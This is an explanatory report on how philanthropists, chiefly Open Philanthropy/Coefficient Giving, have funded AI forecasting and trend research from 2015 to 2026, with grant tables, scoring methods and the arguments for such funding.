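# Philanthropic Funding of Forecasting and AI Trend Research

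## What forecasting and AI trend research are, and who pays for them

Researchers who forecast AI try to put numbers on what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. AI trend research supplies much of their data by repeatedly measuring the computing power that goes into AI systems, the systems' abilities and their use. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risks from AI has paid for both kinds of work. The main recipients have been Epoch AI, AI Impacts, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), says it is interested because major decisions in fields such as national security and public health often rest on intuition or vague language. If an adviser says a war will "probably" break out, nobody knows whether that means 60% or 90%, or can judge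 afterwards how good the advice was.

### Four kinds of work

In judgmental forecasting, people estimate the probability that a defined event will happen by a deadline, and someone scores the estimates when the outcome is clear. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026, according to *Metaculus*, a page about the platform on the news site Improve the News. Questions about AI take the same form. One in a 2026 contest, which readers discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten, was whether the United States would adopt an AI safety statute or executive order that year. Much of the work is deciding in advance exactly what the terms mean, such as what counts as an "AI safety" order.

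The method owes its standing largely to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency set up a tournament of short-term questions on foreign affairs, such as whether certain countries would leave the euro. Tetlock and the decision scientist Barbara Mellers formed one of the five teams that entered, and it beat the others, according to Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting*. Tetlock's work showed that accuracy improves when organisers select good forecasters, train them and combine their estimates, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*. "Superforecasters" are the generalists with unusually good records in such tournaments.

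Surveys of AI researchers rely on respondents' knowledge of the technology rather than their skill at prediction. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. It was the third round of a series that began in 2016. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The broadest question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average curve reached 50% in 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Such estimates are called AI timelines.

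The survey answers are sensitive to wording. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a similar question about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date moved to 2116. Nobody has a full explanation for the gap. The researchers warn that their respondents are experts in AI and may have no particular skill in forecasting it.

AI trend research starts with measuring quantities such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The volunteers who later founded Epoch AI collected figures for the field's landmark systems and reported in 2022 that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. At that rate, compute grows fourfold in one year and about a thousandfold in five. Extending the trend into the future assumes that money, chips and electricity will keep up, so Epoch AI has studied whether the growth can last through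 2030. Epoch AI also collects data on the total stock of hardware. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists its finding that the world's AI computing capacity, which is different from the compute used to train a single model, doubles every seven months.

A worldview investigation is a long report, written by or for a funder, on a question that decides the funder's strategy. The best-known example is the draft that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020 on when to expect "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra used the human brain as a reference point to estimate how much computation training such a system might take, then projected when better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets would make that amount attainable. The median estimate was around 2050. The calculation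 used trend data, but the links between its steps depended on judgment, and most of the debate since has been about those links.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires many resolved questions. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* used about a million of them from four platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

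Calibration is only part of accuracy, because a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the average. The usual summary measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N questions, with pᵢ the stated probability and oᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

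Suppose Ana and Ben forecast ten events, and seven of them happen. Ana gave all ten a 70% chance. Her squared error is 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the other three, so her score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Ben gave 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the three that did not. His squared error is 0.01 every time, so his score is 0.01. Ana is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions and Ben is slightly underconfident, but Ben's forecasts are far more useful because they separate what will happen from what will not.

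The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.25 if they state 90%.

All of this requires an outcome to check the forecast against. The Taiwan question will have one by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's extrapolations can be compared with new data every few months. A survey's 50% date of 2047 is much harder to check. One can score the respondents' nearer-term predictions and infer how good their later ones are, but skill at the first may not carry over to the second. A funder who wants to know about the 2040s often has no other way to judge.

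### The four organisations

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, and became an organisation in April 2022. When it appealed for funds to cover the two years from October 2023, it had 13 staff, a first grant from Open Philanthropy and a host charity, Rethink Priorities, that handled its administration. It is now an independent nonprofit. Its staff maintain public databases of AI models, chips, data centres and investment, run their own tests of new models, and build benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They also model the economic effects of AI and take commissions; the British government's technology department has been a partner. Epoch AI describes itself as neutral towards any agenda, unlike most organisations funded to reduce AI risk.

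Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in using structured arguments to rank philanthropic causes. AI Impacts says they turned to AI risk when they saw how little anyone had researched or written down the relevant considerations, although many decisions, including their own, depended on them. It is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. Its other work includes an estimate of the hardware equivalent to a human brain and a history of sudden jumps in technology. It names philanthropists among its intended readers. In October 2023 AI Impacts had four full-time staff, all of whom are now past contributors. Grace is the only researcher it still lists, and she works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation in Berkeley. The project is still active, and the top post on its blog is a set of answers about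 the expert survey that Grace posted on 31 October 2025.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, a website where anyone can enter probabilities on set questions and see the combined estimate. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. It sells tournaments, private versions of the site and the services of a paid group of "Pro Forecasters". It also works on topics other than AI, and in 2025 it published an index of threats to US democracy and forecasts of federal science funding. Its staff rewrote the site in 2024 and released the code, and Metaculus says outsiders soon made up a third of the code's contributors.

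As of late 2026, Metaculus is running a Metaculus Cup with a $5,000 prize pool, which ends on 1 January 2027. The company also holds regular contests between its professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest contest, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best programs, by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

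The Forecasting Research Institute grew out of Tetlock's circle, with Tetlock as chief scientist. Its first big project was a tournament on threats to humanity, from AI to pandemics, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. In its launch announcement, the institute acknowledged that earlier research had produced a proof of concept but no guide to practical use. It set out to work on very unlikely events, distant events, and questions that will never have a clear answer, which matter most for catastrophic risk but are least suited to ordinary scoring. One technique, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and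 uses that group's forecasts in place of the missing outcome.

For its main AI product, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions in waves. The questions range from next year's best score on a hard programming test to AI's overall effect on society. The panel began in the summer of 2025 and had reached its eighth wave by June 2026, when the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

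The institute also runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. In July 2026 it announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on the test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). This changes what a funder can buy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that AI now equals or beats the best of them on traditional questions. It leaves open how far that success extends to other kinds of questions, starting with conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. Conditional forecasts are close to what a grantmaker needs, since choosing a grant involves estimating what will happen if someone does the work.

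### The funders

Most of the money Coefficient Giving distributes comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made its first forecasting grants in 2015 and started a dedicated forecasting programme in 2024. It closed the programme in March 2026 but continued some grants from other budgets. Its grantmakers also use forecasting themselves, often recording probabilities for what their grants will achieve.

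The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. It has supported AI Impacts and is a main funder of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The FTX Future Fund, funded by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, opened in February 2022. Its interests included better forecasting and other "epistemic institutions". It made a small grant to Metaculus three weeks before FTX went bankrupt that November.

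The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, many to individuals and new projects. In 2026 its parent, EA Funds, announced that the fund was closing and that a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff would replace it. The new fund is starting with about $1 million and treats forecasting as support for its main work on AI safety and governance. Founders Pledge, a London charity, persuades entrepreneurs to promise to donate part of the proceeds from selling their companies, and its researchers advise them on where to give.

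The same few funders support work across the field. QURI, a small maker of forecasting software now in maintenance mode, acknowledges the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving among its backers. Because there are so few funders, whether a line of research continues can depend on one of them changing its mind.

### Cross-cutting and hazard-specific grants

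Most grants against catastrophic risk aim at one danger. In 2016 Open Philanthropy helped Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose researchers study how to build systems that pursue what people actually want. If misaligned AI turned out not to be dangerous, most of the reason for that grant would disappear.

Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to Metaculus was cross-cutting. According to the grant text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development*, Open Philanthropy made the grant because it could lead to better planning tools for itself, its grantees and many others, including tools that would help with extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Grants can be cross-cutting to different degrees, and even one filed under a single risk can be useful for others. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI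 Progress Forecasting Panel* lists its support for the institute's expert panel under AI risk, but the panel's forecasts of capabilities, adoption and economic effects could inform a grant against AI-assisted bioweapons as readily as one against misaligned AI.

The drawback of that breadth is that a forecast reduces risk only when someone who has read it acts differently, whereas Russell's centre can reduce a risk by solving a technical problem. The funders who paid for these forecasts were among the people best placed to act on them. Two questions therefore recur in the history of these grants: how the funders judged what the research was worth, and whether it changed what they spent their money on.

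## The grants from 2015 to 2026

Most of the recorded money for this research came through Coefficient Giving, which recommends grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of them, so the same grant often appears in both organisations' lists. The lists are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, noted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that its public grants database generally left out money from other donors, who supplied about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed in 2024.

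These are the main awards listed by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI's *Funders*. "By 2025" marks awards that Open Philanthropy listed before it changed its name.

| Recipient | Funder | Date | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Open Philanthropy | Jul 2019 | $100,000 | AI forecasting tournament |
| Hypermind | Open Philanthropy | Mar 2021 | $121,124 | AI forecasting tournament |
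| UC Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | Aug 2021 | $53,983 | Course development |
| ARLIS, University of Maryland | Open Philanthropy | Sep 2021 | $7,993,780 | Forecasting platforms |
| University of Pennsylvania | Open Philanthropy | Oct 2021 | $275,000 | Planning a forecasting tournament |
| Metaculus | Open Philanthropy | May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform and services |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | Jun 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
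| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | Dec 2022 | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | Feb 2023 | $188,558 | AI worldview investigations |
| Metaculus | Open Philanthropy | Apr 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | Apr 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | Nov 2023 | $60,000 | Analysis of historical forecasts |
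| Metaculus | Open Philanthropy | Apr 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | Apr 2024 or Feb 2025 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| Sage | Open Philanthropy | May 2024 | $550,000 | Forecasting software |
| Epoch AI | Jaan Tallinn | Jan 2025 | $600,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Likith Govindaiah | Jan 2025 | $400,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Jan 2025 | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
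| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | Feb 2025 | $10,080,000 | Science of forecasting and its use in policy |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | Mar 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | Apr 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | by 2025 | $1,071,000 | Panel of AI experts |
| Metaculus | Open Philanthropy | by 2025 | $532,400 | Forecasting tournaments |
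| Mantic | Open Philanthropy | by 2025 | $610,000 | Forecasting with language models |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Mar 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| Epoch AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | May 2026 | $195,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Jul 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Oct 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
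| Epoch AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Oct 2026 | $451,000 | General support |

Coefficient Giving has awarded Epoch AI $47.8 million, nearly half of it in the last award. The Forecasting Research Institute has received $17.8 million, including the planning grant to Pennsylvania, and Metaculus has received $11.9 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported AI Impacts, but AI Impacts received none of the ten awards that Good Ventures lists under forecasting, which go back to March 2021.

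### Small awards, then large ones

Open Philanthropy had no forecasting team during its first years of making forecasting grants. Its AI governance staff, under Luke Muehlhauser, came to handle the grants alongside their other work. The early awards in the table each paid for a single activity. Metaculus and Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests, were each funded to run one forecasting tournament on AI, and the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt was funded to develop a course.

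The first large award came in September 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave almost $8 million to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland for forecasting platforms aimed at policy. No single award to Metaculus has been as large.

A month later, Philip Tetlock's planning work at the University of Pennsylvania received $275,000. The Forecasting Research Institute held its tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. That December, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy committed $6.3 million (including a June 2023 revision), about 23 times the planning grant. The money was to last three years and pay for a new forecasting platform and tests of different techniques, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*.

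Epoch AI received its first grant, $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, two months after it became an organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the grant under risks from advanced AI, the same category as the later grants to Epoch AI. Ten months after the first grant, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI three and a half times as much.

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, partly because Meta's share price dropped. FTX then collapsed, which ended the FTX Future Fund. According to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), Open Philanthropy paused new commitments against catastrophic risks, lifted the pause early in 2023, and then applied a higher bar for cost-effectiveness. Epoch AI and Metaculus together received about $10 million between February and April of that year, so both presumably met the higher bar.

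Metaculus's platform grants shrank each time, from $5.5 million to $3 million to $2.75 million, but their aim hardly changed. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* describes support for more accurate and better calibrated forecasts on subjects such as AI and biosecurity. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* also mentions the company's paid forecasting services for outside organisations, including tournaments on topics they choose.

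### A programme of its own

Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate area of grantmaking in January 2024 and announced it on 19 February. The team's two full-time members were Benjamin Tereick, who had joined in August 2023 to lead it, and Javier Prieto, who moved from AI governance. Tereick wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* (2024) that the team was still uncertain which kind of project was most promising and would probably fund several kinds. The team wanted both to get more decision-makers to use forecasting and to supply forecasts that could affect decisions. It also ran the organisation's internal forecasting.

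The programme was administered with the work on catastrophic risks but was also open to projects in global health and development. One of its smaller grants was £100,000 over two years to the Centre for Economic Policy Research for work on the macroeconomic impacts of cash transfers. Open Philanthropy also supported Sage, whose tools include Fatebook, where people record and score their own predictions. It gave Mantic $610,000 to improve language models' forecasts and apply them to AI governance.

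The largest award of the period was $10.08 million to the Forecasting Research Institute in February 2025, again for three years. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, it funded basic research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and the search for early warning signs.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that it had made 31 forecasting grants, worth more than $44 million in total. That count excluded its grants to Epoch AI and some grants for forecasting in the ordinary sense. Open Philanthropy used its AI risk budget to fund the institute's panel of AI experts, over two years, and the $532,400 of Metaculus tournaments. The same organisation could therefore apply to either budget, depending on the project, which became important when one of the budgets ended.

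The total is also well below some outside estimates. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Marcus Abramovitch put effective altruists' spending on forecasting at close to $100 million. Abramovitch did not itemise the figure, which also covers other donors and investments in companies such as the prediction market Manifold. Open Philanthropy never funded Manifold, as Tereick (2024) told readers who assumed it had. Abramovitch also wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute had received tens of millions and Sage millions. The awards above add up to less than $18 million for the institute and $550,000 for Sage, so either the two received large sums from elsewhere or Abramovitch rounded up.

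### The call for AI forecasting tools and the end of the fund

On 13 November 2025 Coefficient Giving, as it was by then called, invited proposals for AI systems that would improve forecasts and reasoning. It planned to spend $8–10 million, with typical awards of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* covered two kinds of project. The first included systems that answer forecasting questions directly and tools that help with other parts of forecasting, such as breaking a vague question about a policy's overall effect into smaller questions with measurable answers. The second included tests of whether AI models reason soundly and aids such as fact-checkers. Staff would judge proposals by their chance of success and their potential effect on high-stakes decisions. They had considered whether the funding might accidentally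 speed up AI capabilities, and concluded that the modest sums and the focus on specific uses made a net benefit more likely.

The call closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the programme, by then renamed the Forecasting Fund. It promised to keep evaluating the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, just over two years after its launch. Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, and will keep the fund's web page online until the end of 2026 as a record.

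Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice, but a shortage of money is unlikely to have been the cause. On 12 March, between the notice and the closure, Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation had directed a record amount in 2025, more than $1 billion, and intended to increase its giving significantly. Later in the year, Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main constraint on its AI and biosecurity work. Limited staff time could have been a reason not to keep a separate team for a small budget, but the organisation has not said so.

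The closure affected grantees differently. The Forecasting Research Institute had a three-year award lasting into 2028. Its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, replied to Abramovitch that most of its funding had gone to AI-focused forecasting or to automating forecasting research. Such groups can make a case to an AI fund. Developers of general forecasting tools have a harder time, because the benefits of their work are spread over many subjects and they must now compete with projects aimed directly at AI risk.

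Nuño Sempere, who writes a long-running newsletter about forecasting, told readers on 17 April 2026 that a grant connected with it would not be renewed. Sempere was trying to decide whether to continue the newsletter (Sempere, 2026, *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*).

QURI's connection to the fund's closure is less direct. Its founder, Ozzie Gooen, had spent about seven years on software for estimates under uncertainty, including Guesstimate and the programming language Squiggle. In 2026 Gooen left for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, and QURI stopped developing new software. Gooen's reasons were the job offer, tight budgets for computing and a growing concern that advanced AI might arrive soon, and did not include the fund's closure.

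When someone proposed taking over QURI with about $1 million for two years, Gooen answered that raising even smaller amounts had never been easy, since most funders in effective altruism concentrated on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. Two funders, the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had taken an interest in QURI's kind of work, but both had closed fairly quickly. QURI has enough committed money to keep its main software running for at least four years, but it has no full-time employees.

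### Epoch AI's growth in the same year

In March 2026, the month the Forecasting Fund closed, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million to track data centres. In July it added $600,000 for computing. It then approved a three-year renewal of $68 million, which Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes as more than double its support over the previous four years. Epoch AI is using the money to roughly triple its capacity, with more benchmarks and data, and new programmes on the economics of AI.

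The $22.7 million that Epoch AI lists for October is almost exactly a third of the $68 million renewal, so it is probably the first year's share. If so, Coefficient Giving has committed about $93 million to Epoch AI since 2022, rather than the $47.8 million on the funding page. The renewal alone exceeds the roughly $44 million that Open Philanthropy had reported for its whole forecasting portfolio after ten years of grants.

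Epoch AI dates a grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates a two-year award of the same amount to February 2025. These are almost certainly the same grant. April 2024 fits better, because the other large grants of the period came in April 2023 and April 2025, and a two-year award in February 2025 would have come only two months before another $8.5 million. The February date may reflect a later administrative step. If the grant was made in February 2025, though, Epoch AI received no new grant from Open Philanthropy in 2024.

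Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which provided roughly 96% of the total value of its listed donations with stated amounts. The others add up to about $2.2 million. The dependence was somewhat weaker in 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it raised more than $10 million that year, and $8.57 million of the listed donations came from Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI also earns money from commissions but doesn't publish the amounts. Its clients since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater.

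### Forecasting's share of the budget

When readers of the 2024 announcement questioned the value of forecasting, Tereick replied that it had accounted for only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending so far and that this share was unlikely to change dramatically.

The figures for 2025 are close to that. By one count, the Forecasting Fund's grants for the year totaled $15.9 million, or at most 1.6% of total giving of just over $1 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the $15.9 million was the three-year award to the Forecasting Research Institute. If that award is spread evenly over its term, the share falls to about 0.9%. Grants to Epoch AI in March and April 2025 add a little under one percentage point, so the field received a small part of the budget even when defined broadly.

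In 2026 funding for AI trend research separated from funding for judgmental forecasting, which no longer has its own budget at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving expects its 2026 commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field to exceed $1 billion, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. Epoch AI's three-year renewal is close in size to the more than $70 million that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended for two years of work at Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is more than twice as big.

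## The case for funding research that informs every risk

Supporters of this research argue that the right response to AI risk depends on when very capable AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and whether outsiders will see the change coming, none of which is yet known. They add that the answers bear on every danger from AI, but that few others will pay for the research because everyone can use the results for free. They conclude that philanthropists who want to reduce the risk should fund it. Open Philanthropy staff wrote out much of this argument between 2020 and 2022, when they had trouble finding enough good AI grants to make.

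### Money waiting for answers

Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by driving development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy avoided some goals that looked attractive because its staff could not tell whether achieving them would help or harm. Muehlhauser gave the regulation example in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) and called the problem "sign uncertainty".

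A risk of harm can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. In an example from Open Philanthropy's notes to the essay, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, and the cost of each doubles to $50,000. Open Philanthropy responded partly by funding research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. Its AI governance grants include two to AI Impacts, in 2016 and 2018.

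In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) reported that after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he had found little agreement even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and possibly less agreement than a few years earlier. ("Longtermist" here means concerned with humanity's very long-run future.) If Open Philanthropy had known more clearly which goals to pursue, it could have paid more people to pursue them, including people who did not share its concern for the distant future.

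Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's co-chief executive, listed questions whose answers would change how large sums are spent. One was whether the challenges of AI will become common knowledge while people still have time to work on them. Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, estimated that fewer than 20 people across all organisations worked full-time on such questions.

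The supply of fundable projects has grown a great deal since then, and staff time is now the main limit on Coefficient Giving's AI work. To justify their cost, better forecasts would have to improve the choice among many projects that already look good, which is harder to demonstrate than unspent money.

The uncertainty has lasted, though. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought genius-level AI almost certain within about five years. They were predicting different milestones, but a funder would plan very differently depending on which of them it believed.

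### What the dangers have in common

Some of the unknowns matter for more than one risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out a single research agenda for four risks: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule.

The speed of technological progress is the best candidate for a shared cause. According to Forethought's *Our research*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. New weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races for resources in space could then arrive in quick succession. If they are right, faster progress leaves less time to prepare for each risk, so estimating its pace would help everyone working on any of them.

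Open Philanthropy paid a member of its own staff, Tom Davidson, to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. His report came out in 2023. Such an estimate has a practical advantage over a predicted date for transformative AI, because someone who observes the first stage would then know roughly how much time remains before the last.

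Estimates of this kind still have a place in the funder's strategy. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen name "visibility" as one of three pillars of the funder's grantmaking, alongside safeguards and the capacity of the field. They argue that AI companies cannot fully predict what a new model can do until they have built it. Without outside monitoring, a dangerous ability might come to light only when thousands or millions of people already have access. Most of the visibility work they describe is testing existing models, and forecasts of timelines and the speed of progress are one item further down the list.

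### Four dangers and the forecasts that matter to each

If forecasting and AI trend research inform every risk, it should be possible to name, for each risk, a forecast that would change what a funder does about it.

For misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, the most useful forecast is how hard the problem will be to solve. Karnofsky argued that good evidence of great difficulty would justify spending heavily on persuasion and on coordination between developers, while good evidence that the problem is manageable would justify helping the most careful companies and countries move faster. These programmes are nearly opposite, and specialists cannot say which is right. Karnofsky's 2021 Cold Takes essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents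 put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

Forecasters can't score an answer to "how hard is alignment?", so they need a narrower question. Karnofsky suggested agreeing on informative experiments and asking forecasters on platforms such as Metaculus to predict the results of any that couldn't be run until AI was more advanced. But he admitted that forecasting was "hard to apply" to the questions about the future that mattered most to him. This concession carries weight because he was a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which made its largest grant to Metaculus three months later.

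Misuse is better suited to prediction. Suppose forecasters saw a 5% chance that, within two years, anyone could download a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A funder might then do best to pay for better filters on AI companies' servers. If the forecast rose to 50%, a funder who believed it would move money towards defences outside AI, such as the screening of DNA orders and stocks of protective equipment, because a company's filters don't affect copies running on other people's computers.

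But even the starting point for such a forecast is in dispute. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the think tank RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The papers covered somewhat different conditions. A funder in this position may get more from another experiment than from another round of forecasts.

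Accidents may not require advanced AI. Muehlhauser's 2020 essay gives the example of fairly limited systems that automate key parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an unintended war. To prepare for this risk, a funder needs a forecast of which armed forces will hand which decisions to software, and by when. Knowing when AI will match human researchers would help little. If adoption looked likely within the next few years, that would favour immediate work on testing methods and on agreements between the militaries concerned. Muehlhauser added that philanthropic money might have little influence over this danger. If so, even an accurate forecast would not change what the funder should do.

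Structural harms, such as mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power, can occur without any AI system failing or anyone misusing one. Davidson's question of how long the step from partial to full automation will take matters most for these harms. If it takes ten years, legislatures can respond in the ordinary way, and a funder can support the economists who advise them. If it takes one year, officials will need rules and international agreements ready beforehand, and the funder should pay people to draft them now.

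Forecasts can therefore inform work on every danger, but most of the useful information comes from four different forecasts. Three of them concern a specific experiment, biological ability and military practice. Staff who work on those dangers could commission these three from their own budgets. The speed of AI progress is the main quantity that affects all the dangers, because it determines how much time there is to act.

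### Slow work and urgent work

Knowing when the most important decisions will be made helps a funder choose between projects that take years to produce results and projects that produce them immediately. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032. If the decisions come in 2029, the same money would do more if it funded someone already trained. If they come in 2045, training the student is probably the better investment, since he or she could lead a laboratory or a government office by then. This holds whether the student plans to study alignment, pathogens, military software or labour markets.

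Muehlhauser faced this choice when giving career advice in a 2021 essay. The essay describes a possible "crunch time", when people make the most important decisions about AI. Muehlhauser guesses that if one occurs this century, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. A main suggestion was to build credibility over many years, for instance through a technology policy fellowship. That advice works well for a crunch in the 2040s but much less well if it starts in 2027. Because the likely start dates span 35 years, a funder has to pay for both slow and urgent work. A narrower range would let it concentrate on one.

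A funder with an endowment also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to invest. Karnofsky estimated that the major funders with these concerns had tens of billions of dollars between them, and that raising their investment returns by one percentage point a year could earn more than $1 billion over a decade. One option was to buy shares that would do well if AI arrived sooner than expected, which is when funders would most need the money. Timing also appears in a job title at Coefficient Giving, which has listed a managing director for "Short Timelines Special Projects".

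Knowing when transformative AI will arrive is much less useful for choosing which risk to address. If news of faster progress doubles the value of urgent grants against both misalignment and bioweapons, their ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only when the news affects some risks more than others. For example, a funder who learned that transformative AI was 50 years away would have reason to worry relatively more about misuse of today's systems.

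Two funders can also agree on when advanced AI will arrive and disagree about what to do. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay describes a "caution" view, on which the worst outcomes come from haste, and a "competition" view, on which the main question is who develops advanced AI first. If both funders expect it in five years, the one with the caution view tries to slow development and build trust between governments, while the one with the competition view may try to speed up the country or company it trusts most. They disagree about how dangerous misalignment is and how much to trust the leading contenders, and a more accurate forecast of the arrival date would not resolve either disagreement.

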